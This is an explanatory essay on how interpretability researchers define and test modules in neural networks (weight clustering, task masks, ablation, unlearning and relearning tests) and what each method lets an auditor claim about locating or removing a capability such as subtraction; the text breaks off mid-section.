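# Functional and structural definitions of a module in a neural network, and what each lets an auditor claim

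## What is a module, and what does an audit ask of it?

A module in a neural network is a part that people can describe, test or change with limited reference to the rest. Suppose a client asks an auditor where in a language model subtraction happens, and whether the developer can delete it. Subtraction is a convenient stand-in because its results are plainly right or wrong. The same two questions come up for knowledge of pathogens or computer intrusion, where the answers matter much more.

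Both questions assume that there is a subtraction module. Researchers have not agreed on what would count as one. *Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) calls the definition and measurement of modularity an open problem. Researchers use at least three definitions, which can identify different modules in the same network.

### Weights, units and layers

A neural network computes its output through many arithmetic steps. Its weights are numbers learned during training that stay fixed when people use the model. Its activations are numbers it computes anew for each input. A unit, or neuron, is the smallest part that has its own activation.

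Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words, pieces of words, numbers) and keeps a running list of numbers, $h$, for each token. Every layer adds to that list twice. The attention part moves information between tokens, so that both numbers in a sum can influence the position after the equals sign. The MLP, short for multi-layer perceptron, then works on each position separately:

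$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

Here $W_1$ and $W_2$ are tables of weights and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are constants, all set by training, and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function. Each unit has one row of $W_1$, which determines what activates it, and one column of $W_2$, which determines what it adds to the list when active.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of models, reports that single units often respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human reader. This makes auditing harder than it would be if every unit had one job. The usual explanation for the overlap is that a network represents more features than it has units, so features have to share units. The survey uses "feature" to mean a structure in the space of a layer's activations, often a direction, that goes along with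 some concept and changes the model's behaviour when someone strengthens or weakens it. Such a direction need not line up with any single unit. A set of directions spans a subspace.

A network can have modules even when its computations share units. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) explain why geometrically in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*. If two computations use separate units and we rotate the space of activations, every unit then takes part in both computations, but each computation still has its own subspace. Sharing may, however, rule out modules made of whole units.

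### Three definitions

On the weight-based definition, a module is a set or component of weights that separates from the other weights. The simplest case is a group of units with strong connections to each other and few to units outside the group. *Neuronal Group Communication for Efficient Neural representation* (2025) describes the ideal, in which a table of the weights, with units listed group by group, has nonzero entries only in square blocks along its diagonal. A parameter component is one of several weight vectors that add up to the network's full weights, so a single weight can belong partly to several components. The subtraction module would be a block or a component that turns out to matter for subtraction. An auditor who looks only at connections finds the part first and then has to work out what it does.

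Under the feature-based definition, a module is the set of units or directions that respond to, or write, the same feature. Lange and colleagues distinguish "upstream" measures, which group units by how they react to changes in the input, from "downstream" measures, which group them by their effect on the output. An upstream measure would define the subtraction module as whatever responds to a minus sign between two numbers, while a downstream measure would define it as whatever raises the score of correct differences. These sets may differ, so an auditor has to say which one they mean.

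Under the population definition, a module is a collection of many small heuristics, identified statistically, that together serve one role. A heuristic is a simple rule that fires on one pattern of inputs and raises the score of some outputs. A role is the job a part does for the whole network, such as producing correct answers to subtractions. The definition builds on *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), which studied arithmetic in four models, chiefly Llama3-8B. When a model is given "226 − 68 =", units with different triggers each add a little to the score of 158. One of them is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180. The subtraction module would be all such units, about 200 in each of 16 layers. They need not share a feature or be strongly connected to one another. Nikankin and colleagues call the collection a "bag of heuristics",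 and calling it a module is a further claim that needs its own evidence.

### Structural and functional

Researchers usually call a definition structural if it is based on weights and functional if it is based on activations or behaviour. The feature-based and population definitions are therefore functional. The contrast comes from neuroscience, which distinguishes a brain's physical wiring from the joint activity of its regions. Network science contributed a score that compares the share of connections falling inside groups with the share expected in a randomly wired network. Béna and Goodman (2024), in *Dynamics of Specialization in Neural Modules under Resource Constraints*, apply both ideas to artificial networks and warn that separation in the wiring does not guarantee separate functions.

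Some methods combine the structural and functional definitions, though. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) applies the same network-science score to one layer twice, once to its weights and once to the correlations between its units' activities. So a tool designed to analyze wiring can also return a functional module. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, froze the weights of a trained network, chose a subtask, and trained a mask that keeps or drops each weight, with a penalty that encourages the mask to drop weights the subtask doesn't need. The result is a set of weights, which is a structural object, but they selected it by its performance on the subtask.

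It seems more useful to ask separately what kind of object a method returns and what evidence was used to select it. The kind of object affects what a developer could delete. A developer can permanently set weights to zero, but a direction in activation space exists only while the model runs, so erasing it permanently means editing the weights that read or write it. The evidence limits what an auditor may say the object does.

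### What a location claim has to show

The statement "subtraction happens in this part" contains three testable claims: that the part is sufficient for subtraction, necessary for it, and selective to it. The tests all use ablation, which means switching something off, by setting it to zero or to its average value, to see what changes. The part is often a circuit, a subset of a model's parts that researchers claim carries out a given task.

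Sufficiency means that the part alone does the task. The auditor ablates everything else and checks whether the model still subtracts. Faithfulness measures the share of the model's behaviour on a task that a circuit keeps when everything outside it is ablated. The scale runs from 0, with every part ablated, to 1 for the intact model. The circuit that Nikankin and colleagues found for arithmetic in Llama3-8B scored 0.96 on average over the four basic operations. Sufficiency is easy to achieve with a large circuit, since the whole model is trivially sufficient for everything it can do. Barez and colleagues note that researchers often reserve "faithful" for circuits that are both sufficient and necessary, so two audits could use the word for different results.

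Necessity means that the task fails without the part. High faithfulness does not establish this. As *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) explains, components elsewhere may compensate once the circuit is gone, in which case the intact model never depended on it as much as the score suggested. There is a risk in the opposite direction too, because taking a large piece out of any network does some harm, whatever the piece was for. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, correct for this with a control set, a random choice of other parts that matches the circuit in number and type:

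$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the control set} - \text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}$$

Suppose a model gets 90% of subtractions right, but only 80% when the control set is removed and 20% when the circuit is removed instead. The circuit's necessity score is (80 − 20)/90, or about 0.67. If removing the control set did as much damage as removing the circuit, the score would be zero, however low the model's accuracy fell.

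A part is selective for a task if removing it leaves other tasks intact. (Neuroscientists also call a cell selective if it responds more to one kind of stimulus than to others, which is a weaker property.) A part can be necessary for a task without being at all selective, because it may be necessary for nearly every task. Li and Subramani found this pattern in five models of two to four billion parameters, on six tasks that included addition. They first built circuits out of whole MLPs and attention heads, the parallel pieces of an attention layer. With one of their two methods for finding circuits, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating other tasks' circuits did. With circuits built from single units, the gap was 29.4 points. Subtraction is a hard case even at that finer level, because Nikankin and colleagues report that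 only about 45% of the important units for each arithmetic operation are unique to it. Switching off the units for subtraction would therefore remove some that addition, multiplication or division needs. An auditor who claims selectivity should list the tasks that were supposed to be unaffected, including closely related ones.

If one ablation makes subtraction collapse while translation survives, subtraction may simply be the more fragile of the two, and almost any damage might have had the same effect. Double dissociation rules this out by requiring that ablating one part harms only task A and ablating another harms only task B. Saha and colleagues borrow this standard from studies of brain damage. They trained small recurrent networks, which process their input step by step, on simple cognitive tasks. In one type of network, ablating whole units gave a dissociation index of 0.00 for a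 pair of unrelated tasks, while ablating subspaces found with a learned linear map gave 0.47. Whether an auditor finds a module can therefore depend on whether the auditor looks among units or subspaces.

Their evidence on language models is weaker. They checked whether sentences with the same grammar, or the same meaning, lie close together in the matching subspace, but did not test what the model can still do without that subspace. Double dissociation also has critics. Béna and Goodman cite work showing that studies which damage one site at a time can mislead about causes, even when they report a double dissociation. For example, this could happen if two parts back each other up, since losing either one alone might do no visible harm.

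Few parts of a network will cleanly pass every test. Barez and colleagues write that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60 to 80% of the variation in the behaviour. An honest claim about where a behaviour is located will therefore usually include a score for each test and the size of the part.

### What a removal claim adds

A removal claim needs sufficiency, necessity and selectivity, and then a test of whether the capability comes back. Sufficiency matters because ablating one necessary component can make the model fail while leaving the rest of the mechanism intact. For example, the arithmetic circuits in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* contain a few attention heads that copy operands or operators to the position where the answer forms. Ablating a head that copies the minus sign might well stop the model from subtracting, but the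 units that promote correct differences would still be in place, and a little training could bring the minus sign to them by another route.

A capability that no longer shows in a model's outputs may therefore be suppressed rather than removed. It counts as removed only if the model would have to learn it again almost from scratch. Much of the research on unlearning, which tries to make trained models forget things, aims only at suppression. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning methods, describes a family of methods that act on the prompt, the activations or the output scores to keep unwanted material from appearing. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) adds an intermediate stage, in which the knowledge inside the model is weaker but not gone, and treats true forgetting in large language models as an unsolved problem. Suppression can be a reasonable safeguard against people who can only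 send prompts to a model, but it protects much less against someone who holds the weights and can train them further. An audit report that says "removed" when the evidence shows "suppressed" would mislead the readers who need to know the difference.

The relearning test addresses this directly by briefly training the model further and measuring how fast the supposedly removed capability returns. The number of training steps means little without a comparison. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), an edited model recovered a secret after one step, while the unedited model needed two steps to reach the same level. The most informative comparison is with a model that never had the capability, because that is the state the developer claims to have reached.

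A slow return does not prove removal either. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports relearning attacks on several unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, and some versions recovered little because their general behaviour had already collapsed. A model that has lost most of its abilities will look resistant to relearning subtraction. The auditor has to establish selectivity before counting a slow return as evidence of removal.

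## Can connections alone show where the modules are?

If the weight-based definition worked, an auditor could look for a subtraction module without running the model or writing test questions, because a model's weights are a file of fixed numbers. The auditor would turn the weights into a graph and check whether the graph separates into groups.

### From weights to a score

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) describes a method, reused in later work, for turning a network into a graph. Every unit becomes a node, including the inputs and outputs. An edge joins two units in neighbouring layers, and its strength is the absolute value of the weight between them, so a weight of −3 counts as much as a weight of 3. The graph omits biases, the constants that a layer adds to each unit's total.

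A clustering then puts each node into one group. The usual score for a clustering is Q, network science's comparison with random wiring:

$$Q = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j}\left(A_{ij} - \frac{k_i k_j}{2m}\right)\delta(c_i,c_j)$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the strength of the edge between units $i$ and $j$, $k_i$ is the total strength of the edges at unit $i$, and $m$ is the total strength of all edges. The last factor is 1 if the two units share a group and 0 if they don't. The term $k_i k_j/2m$ is the expected strength between the two units if the network were rewired at random while keeping each unit's total. A Q of 0 means the groups are no denser than expected by chance. With two equal groups, Q cannot exceed 0.5.

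Filan and colleagues used a different score, the normalised cut. For each cluster, they divided the total strength of the connections leaving it by the total strength of all connections at its units, then summed these fractions. A low cut means the clusters are well separated. They asked for 12 clusters. Twelve equal groups drawn at random would score about 11, because about eleven-twelfths of each group's connections would lead to other groups. A large network has too many possible groupings to check them all, so they used spectral clustering, which computes coordinates for each unit from the graph's connections and groups units that land close together.

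### What ordinary training produces

A network can get a low cut just because a few of its weights are very large. To control for this, the same researchers shuffled the weights within each layer and clustered the shuffled networks too. The early results depended heavily on the task. The networks in *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) had all been pruned, meaning that small weights were deleted during training. Every network trained on pictures of clothing was more clusterable than all 320 of its shuffles, as were two-thirds of those trained on handwritten digits, but only one of the ten trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Five of those ten were less clusterable than every shuffle. In 2021 Filan and colleagues found that larger image classifiers were reliably more clusterable than 99 of 100 shuffles.

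Beating a shuffled network is a low bar, though, and the clusters may still have many connections between them. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, measured this more directly, as the share of squared weight that lies inside clusters:

$$C = \frac{\sum_{i,j\ \text{in the same cluster}} W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2}$$

With $k$ equal clusters, the score expected by chance is $1/k$. A network trained on CIFAR-10 scored about 0.6 with two clusters, compared with 0.5 by chance. The small language model Pythia-70m also scored 0.60 with two clusters, but with four it scored 0.24, slightly below the chance score of 0.25. If larger language models are similar, an auditor who clusters the weights of a finished model will find little to report.

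That could mean that the model has no separate functions, or that its weights don't show them. In *Neural Sculpting*, Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023) used a task where the answer was known, with four binary inputs and four outputs. Two outputs depended only on the first two inputs, and the other two only on the remaining inputs. They trained nine networks until each answered perfectly. For each input-output pair, they then multiplied the absolute weights along every path between the two and added up the products. In the three networks with one hidden layer, the totals were clearly lower for unrelated pairs than for related ones. The test could not establish this difference in the six deeper networks.

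The deeper networks must still have kept the two halves of the task apart, because they gave correct answers. Presumably positive weights offset negative ones along the unwanted paths, which a sum of absolute values cannot show. Patil and colleagues could recover the two halves by pruning connections and retraining until any further pruning reduced accuracy. For tasks in which several outputs reuse the same intermediate result, they had to prune whole units first. The resulting networks were different from the ones they had started with.

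### A network with known wiring

Even if an auditor finds clean clusters, the network may not divide its work to match them. Béna and Goodman tested this by setting the wiring themselves and measuring how the networks divided their work after training.

The first version of their experiment, from 2021, used two recurrent subnetworks of 100 units each. Each subnetwork was densely connected internally, and a fraction $p$ of the possible connections ran between the subnetworks in each direction. Each subnetwork received an image of one handwritten digit. The whole network had to output one of the two digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. Each subnetwork can therefore recognise its own digit without help and needs only one bit from the other subnetwork, namely whether the other digit is odd.

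In this design Q follows directly from $p$. If each subnetwork has $n$ units, there are $2n^2$ connections inside the subnetworks and $2pn^2$ between them. A share of $1/(1+p)$ is therefore internal, while random wiring would make half of the connections internal:

$$Q = \frac{1}{1+p} - \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1-p}{2(1+p)}$$

They measured specialisation in three ways:

- They froze the trained network and trained a new output through a narrow layer of five units, to see how well each subnetwork's activity supported naming either digit.
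- They trained a mask over the frozen weights that selects the ones useful for naming one digit.
- They held one digit fixed, varied the other, and checked how strongly a subnetwork's activity stayed correlated.

Each measure gives a subnetwork one score per digit, and specialisation depends on the difference between the two scores. If each subnetwork scores 0.9 on its own digit and 0.1 on the other, specialisation is 0.8. If both score 0.9 on both digits, specialisation is zero.

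Solving the formula for $p$ gives $p = (1-2Q)/(1+2Q)$, which shows how much wiring each value of Q leaves in place:

| Q | Cross-connections present | Number in each direction, out of 10,000 | Specialisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 18% | about 1,800 | little or none |
| 0.40 | 11% | about 1,100 | the weight-mask measure starts to rise |
| 0.49 | 1% | about 100 | the other two measures start to rise |

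Two of the three measures rose only when about 99% of the possible cross-connections were missing. The two halves of a network with Q = 0.35 had hardly specialized, even though that score makes the network look modular.

*Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation* (2026) offers a possible explanation but does not test it on this network. Q counts only direct connections, while a recurrent network passes signals over several steps. On this account, separate wiring leads to separate functions only if these longer routes also stay inside the modules. With 18% of the cross-connections present, a unit has on average about 36 two-step routes to each unit in the other subnetwork and about 103 to each unit in its own. With 1% present, these averages are about 2 and 100.

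Béna and Goodman also noted that very sparse wiring was enough to solve their task because the subnetworks had to exchange only one bit. A task that needs more communication might show specialisation at lower values of Q.

Béna and Goodman changed much of the set-up for the version published in *Nature Communications* in January 2025. They used subnetworks of 25 units, and replaced the five-unit output and the mask with a probe and an ablation test. The probe is a small separate network trained to read a digit from one subnetwork's activity. For the ablation test, they trained one output on both subnetworks together, then switched one subnetwork off and measured the loss in performance. The main finding held up. Specialisation was weak even above Q = 0.4 and rose sharply only near the maximum. Near the maximum, however, the networks were poor at the task. Those with the sparsest cross-connections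 got only about 60% of answers right, which the paper describes as slightly above chance.

The new version also varied the conditions. Specialisation fell when the two digits were often the same, because recognising one then usually identified the other. It rose when connections or units were scarce. When both subnetworks saw both digits, the size of the subnetworks mattered most, and they specialised once each was too small to recognise both digits by itself. Whether separate wiring means separate functions therefore depends partly on how often two inputs occur together in the training data, which an auditor cannot check from the weights alone.

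Function can also separate before the wiring does. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* tracked functional and structural modularity during training on a working-memory task. In the ten of twenty trials that ended with robust structural separation, the modularity of the units' activity rose within the first 300 training steps, and that of the weights followed more slowly. An auditor who clustered the weights early in training would have missed an existing division of labour.

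### What the graph leaves out

Connections alone can mislead partly because the graph leaves out the biases, which help determine whether a unit ever fires. A ReLU unit adds its bias to the weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a unit's two inputs always lie between 0 and 1, its incoming weights are 2 and 3, and its bias is −6. The total can never exceed −1, so the unit never fires. Its connections still enter the graph at full strength and can make two clusters look more closely connected, even though deleting the unit would not change the network's output. If the bias were 0, the unit would fire on almost every input, but the graph would be the same.

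An auditor could reasonably run the model on many inputs and drop the units that never fire, but the modules would then be identified from activations as well as weights.

Rescaling is harder to deal with. Suppose a ReLU unit has one incoming weight of 2, a bias of 1 and one outgoing weight of 3. On an input of 4, its total is 2 × 4 + 1 = 9, and it passes on 9 × 3 = 27. If we multiply the incoming weight and the bias by 10 and divide the outgoing weight by 10, the total becomes 20 × 4 + 10 = 90, and the unit still passes on 90 × 0.3 = 27. The two versions give the same output on every other input too, because multiplying a total by 10 never changes its sign.

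The graph, however, has changed a great deal. The unit's incoming edge has gone from a strength of 2 to 20, and its outgoing edge from 3 to 0.3. If the incoming edge comes from cluster A and the outgoing edge leads to cluster B, the unit was slightly closer to B and now clearly belongs with A. Anyone with access to the weights could rescale thousands of units this way, each by its own factor, and get a different clustering for a model that behaves identically. A developer who wanted a tidier graph for an audit could try this without retraining the model.

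One remedy is to fix the scale, for example by requiring every unit's incoming weights to have the same overall size. Filan and colleagues normalised weights in this spirit when they trained networks to be clusterable. But the auditor then has to choose a convention, and another reasonable choice may give other clusters. (The exchange is exact for ReLU units. Smooth activation functions, common in language models, do not allow it in quite this form.)

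Also, clustering a graph whose nodes are units can return only groups of units. If the subtraction module is a subspace that cuts across units, as the work of Saha and colleagues suggests it could be, no clustering of this graph will find it, however good the score.

### Training for separate weights

Developers can also train a network so that its connections form clusters. Filan and colleagues did this in 2021 for small digit classifiers, with little loss of accuracy. Two 2025 studies of whether such clusters do different jobs reached different conclusions.

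Golechha and colleagues added their clusterability measure to the training objective:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE} - \lambda C$$

The first term is the usual prediction error, and $\lambda$ sets how much clustering counts. Training with this loss was very effective at changing the weights. Two rounds of fine-tuning raised Pythia-70m's clustering score from 0.24 to 0.97 with four clusters. A one-layer transformer learned to add numbers modulo 113 perfectly, with every component fully clustered.

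They then tested the clusters by ablation, either leaving only one cluster on to see whether it was sufficient, or switching only that cluster off to see whether it was necessary. In a clustered image network, one cluster was both sufficient and necessary for recognising trucks. But groups of units in a network trained without the extra term also specialised in image classes. In the language model Gemma-1B, fine-tuned on chemistry questions, the clusters did not specialise in kinds of question, with or without the extra term, and the clustered model performed worse. The GPT-2 results are hard to interpret because the paper's descriptions of them seem to conflict. In one passage, single clusters of the clustered model fail on 80% of samples, far more than in the ordinary model. In another, about 30% of samples in the ordinary model need all four clusters, compared with about 1% in the clustered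 model.

The choice of clusters may explain part of this. Golechha and colleagues cut each layer into equal blocks of neighbouring units and trained the model to fit them, rather than finding natural groups of units and strengthening those. They could push C close to 1 on an arbitrary division, so a high score in a model trained this way is no evidence that the task divides along the same lines. Each block also covered only a single table of weights, so later layers can mix whatever the blocks kept apart.

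The clustered image network did have smaller circuits. When Golechha and colleagues pruned everything that didn't help recognise a given class, the ordinary network kept on average 61% more parameters than the clustered one. The extra term discouraged only 1,024 of the network's 271,424 parameters, so the difference probably reflects a real reorganisation. Smaller circuits would save an auditor work, but they don't make each cluster a module with its own function.

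Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, got much clearer modules. They worked with reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn rewards. Their networks had two hidden layers of 32 units and steered an agent through tiny grid worlds, where it had to reach a goal without hitting moving obstacles, or go to the right one of two keys. They gave each unit a position on a plane and penalised long connections:

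$$\mathcal{L}_{cc} = \lambda_{cc}\sum_{i,j}\log\big((d_{ij}-d_s)\,|w_{ij}|+1\big)$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between two units, and $d_s$ adjusts how much distance counts relative to weight size. The training procedure also occasionally swapped the positions of strongly connected units if this lowered the penalty, so clusters could form wherever they suited the task. The researchers then pruned the smallest weights and trained further without the penalty.

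The networks split into modules for different axes of movement, one for left and right and one for up and down. To find these modules automatically, Soligo and colleagues first used a standard algorithm that searches for the grouping with the highest Q. It worked badly on layered networks, because it split modules between layers and could not assign inputs that feed many units to a module. They therefore added a second criterion that rewards groupings that match the correlations between units' activities, so the method uses both structural and functional evidence.

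They checked what the modules did by setting all of one module's parameters to −50, which effectively disables it. In the three-dimensional obstacle world, this cut forward and backward moves by 83%. In the key world, disabling one module cut up and down moves by 95%. In a key-world network trained with a weaker penalty, the reductions were 91% for one module and only 42% for the other. In the obstacle worlds, the agent reached its goal less often with a module disabled, but the share of its actions that failed did not rise, so the remaining module still worked properly. This is close to the double dissociation an auditor would want, although the tasks are very simple.

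At the point where modules appeared, the agent's success rate fell by 11.4% and 12.5% in the two obstacle worlds and by 0.8% in the key world. Training took 17% longer on average, but the final networks had 89 to 96.5% fewer parameters than networks trained without the penalty.

Béna and Goodman's conditions may explain why this worked so much better than the clustered language models. Movement along one axis depends mostly on coordinates along that axis, so both the inputs and the actions separate well. The pruned networks also had few spare connections. Chemistry questions have no such obvious split, and Gemma-1B has far more weights than the grid-world networks. Soligo and colleagues offer their three environments only as a proof of concept, so it is unclear whether a penalty on long connections would produce useful modules in a large language model.

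An auditor who receives a finished model can't use these methods without changing the model. A developer could use them before release, but would still have to show by ablation what each module does, as both studies did. Some connections will also survive the penalty because the task needs them. In the key world, both movement modules kept using the input that identifies the target key, however strong the penalty was. Addition and subtraction both have to read the same two numbers, so a subtraction module produced by this kind of training would probably share its inputs with addition.

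## Can a task pick out the weights that perform it?

An auditor who cannot find subtraction in a model's connections can instead look for the weights the model needs to subtract correctly. Csordás and colleagues developed a method for this in 2020, and Béna and Goodman's weight-mask measure is a version of it. Because the method selects weights by performance on the task, the auditor knows from the start what the selected weights should do.

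### Training a mask

Once the network has learned its whole task, its weights stay frozen and further training changes only the mask.

1. Choose a target task, usually part of what the network has already learned, such as the additions from a mixed set of additions and multiplications.
2. Give each weight $w_i$ a number $l_i$, which sets the probability of keeping that weight, $\sigma(l_i) = 1/(1+e^{-l_i})$. Every probability starts at 0.9.
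3. At each training step, draw a 1 (keep) or a 0 (drop) for every weight with these probabilities, and run the thinned network on the target task.
4. Adjust the $l_i$ to lower the error on the target task plus a penalty, $\alpha\sum_i l_i$, which makes keeping weights costly.
5. At the end, keep every weight whose probability is above 0.5 and drop the rest.

Step 4 needs a trick, because gradient descent works by making small changes and a draw of 0 or 1 can't change slightly. Csordás and colleagues therefore draw a smooth value first and round it:

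$$s_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{l_i - \log(\log U_1/\log U_2)}{\tau}\right), \qquad b_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s_i > 0.5\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $U_1$ and $U_2$ are random numbers between 0 and 1, and $\tau$ is a constant set to 1. The network computes with the rounded value $b_i$, while training calculates its adjustments as if the network had used $s_i$. Rounding avoids fractional masks, which could rescale the weights and so make the network compute a different function.

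Dropping a weight that is useless for addition doesn't reduce accuracy, so the penalty gradually removes it from the mask. If $\alpha$ is too small, the mask keeps weights that the task doesn't need, and two tasks will seem to share more weights than they do, while too large a value makes the mask drop weights that the task needs. Csordás and colleagues set $\alpha$ by training a mask on the full task, raising $\alpha$ until accuracy starts to fall, and then lowering it slightly.

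The finished mask tests whether the selected weights are sufficient for addition. Inverting the mask, so that the network keeps only the other weights, tests whether the selected weights are necessary and selective for addition.

### Specialisation and reuse

Csordás and colleagues looked for specialisation, where a network uses different weights for very different functions, and reuse, where it uses the same weights for a function wherever that function comes up.

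To test specialisation, they trained networks to add or multiply two-digit numbers, keeping the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same input and output units, and an extra input indicated which to perform. They tried a feedforward network, which passes signals through its layers once, and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network.

The two operations shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the layers between, perhaps because the outer layers also handle the switch between operations. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, so even if every addition weight also served multiplication, the shared weights would make up only 1/3.8, or 26%, of all the weights in use. Because this limits the measured overlap, Csordás and colleagues relied mainly on what the networks could still do under each mask.

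With only the weights for one operation, both networks got that operation 100% right and the other at most 3% right. That looks like a clean separation, but the inverted masks gave a different picture:

| Network | Weights removed | Addition | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | those for addition | 13% | 69% |
| Feedforward | those for multiplication | 20% | 17% |
| LSTM | those for addition | 2% | 6% |
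| LSTM | those for multiplication | 1% | 2% |

In the LSTM, each set of weights was sufficient and necessary for its operation but not at all selective. Only one of the four removals left the other operation mostly working. An auditor who stopped after the first test could have reported that a developer could safely delete the addition module, when deleting it would have destroyed multiplication too.

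Weights separated better by task in image classifiers. Csordás and colleagues trained masks on nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so that the masks would remove weights needed only for the tenth. Accuracy on the omitted class fell by 40 to 60% in a simple network and by almost 100% in a much deeper one, with little effect on the other classes.

### One function, held twice

The test of reuse gave the more surprising result. The networks had to compute two sums, $a+b$ and $c+d$, again keeping the last two digits. Each sum had its own input and output units, but the problem and the range of numbers were the same, so a network could have learned one adder and used it for both. The feedforward network received one pair of numbers at a time because it could not have used one adder for both pairs at once.

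| Network | Weights removed | $a+b$ | $c+d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | those for $a+b$ | 20% | 94% |
| Feedforward | those for $c+d$ | 92% | 21% |
| LSTM | those for $a+b$ | 2% | 100% |
| LSTM | those for $c+d$ | 99% | 2% |

The networks had learned addition twice, in largely separate weights. To check that the method could detect shared weights, Csordás and colleagues edited a trained feedforward network so that both pairs reached its hidden layers in the same form. The masks for the two sums then overlapped almost perfectly in those layers.

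In such a network, two sets of weights fill the role of "the adder". If a developer deletes the first set, the network can still add the second pair of inputs, but an auditor who tests only the first pair would not notice this remaining ability. The LSTM's results amount to a double dissociation, since removing either set harms only one sum. A double dissociation can therefore show that two parts are separate without showing that they do different things.

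There may be more than two copies. In a further test, Csordás and colleagues removed one sum's weights from the hidden layers only, leaving the input and output layers complete. The networks then got about 90% right on both sums. The remaining weights evidently contained another way to add. The mask had left it out because the penalty favours a small set of weights that is sufficient for the task, so a mask can easily miss a backup.

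Csordás and colleagues suspect that reuse is hard to learn because the same weights have to both transform the numbers and route them. To share an adder, a network must convert both pairs to a common format and send each result to the right place. Reuse is easier for transformers in one respect, because each layer applies the same weights at every position in the text. A transformer could therefore use one multiplier to compute $a \times b$ and $c \times d$ in parallel. But if it computes $a \times b \times c$ one multiplication at a time, the second has to happen in a later layer, which has its own weights.

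Transformers trained on school mathematics also showed signs of duplication. A separate model was trained for each of five kinds of problem, one of which was addition and subtraction. When masks trained on easy problems were applied to hard ones that follow the same rules, accuracy dropped in all five cases. The size of the drop is hard to interpret because the hard sets could include some easy problems. Still, an auditor who locates subtraction using only small numbers may miss weights that the model needs for larger ones.

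### Masks on untrained networks

The main objection is that training a mask is itself a form of learning. If 20 weights feed into a unit, there are $2^{20}$, or about a million, ways to choose which to keep. Some of these choices may come close to what a task needs, even if the weights are random.

A mask can make a network with random, untrained weights perform a task. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019) describes one such network that classified 80% of handwritten digits correctly with the right mask, compared with 10% for guessing. That mask came from training the same network, but *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) reports 65.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for masks learned directly on random weights, and introduces a better search method that matched an ordinary trained network. Theoretical results also support this. According to *Uncovering a Winning Lottery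 Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026), pruning alone can turn a random network into a close approximation of any ReLU network of width $n$ and depth $l$, provided the random network is twice as deep and wider by a factor that grows only with $\log(nl)$. *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (2025) extends such proofs to transformers, and *Double-Scoring* (2026) treats the existence of these subnetworks as settled.

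A mask that scores 100% on subtraction shows that some subset of the model's weights can subtract, but not that the model uses that subset.

The natural control is to train the same kind of mask on the same architecture with untrained weights. *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (2021) compares the accuracy of masks trained on a pretrained language model with that of masks trained on versions of the model whose weights have been reset to random values. A good method should score high on the pretrained model and low on the reset ones. If the scores are similar, the mask probably learned the task by itself.

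As another check, Csordás and colleagues applied a mask to about half of a network's layers and left the rest intact. If the mask had created a new computation, the masked layers should no longer have worked with the unmasked ones. Accuracy fell only slightly in almost every case. The exception was a large feedforward network on the two-sum task, where they think the mask may have cut several parallel routes in half.

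In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) combined the untrained control with removal to test whether networks divide a task into steps they weren't separately trained on. Their image networks had to find the odd one out among four pictures, each showing two shapes. In one version, three of the pictures showed one shape inside the other and touching it, and the fourth broke this rule. A network could solve this by checking "inside" and "touching" separately, so they trained a mask to select the weights for each check, then removed those weights. They did the same with the language model BERT-Small, using checks such as whether a subject is singular.

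Many of the trained networks behaved as if the checks were separate, but the evidence was uneven. When the rule combined whether shapes touched with how many there were, one type of image network seemed to check for touching in a compact subnetwork, while counting was more spread out.

Masks on untrained networks could also select weights that performed one check and not the other, so sufficiency did not distinguish trained networks from untrained ones. Removing the selected weights did, since it reduced untrained image networks to chance accuracy on everything and often made untrained language models lose the wrong check. But three of the trained results, including the one for counting, did not differ significantly from the untrained ones.

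The comparison also somewhat favours the trained networks. Lepori and colleagues searched up to 24 combinations of settings for each trained network and check, and chose the one that made the removal results look most modular on validation data. They then reused those settings on the untrained networks without searching again. An auditor who tunes a mask this way should search as thoroughly for the control's settings.

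Researchers still use these masks. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) applies them to speech models and adds a second mask for the connections between parts. But the general question remains open. *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* (2026) calls the evidence for functional modules mixed.

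### Silencing one weight at a time

It is also possible to find a task's weights without training a mask. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, set each weight to zero in turn and measured how much the output for each task changed:

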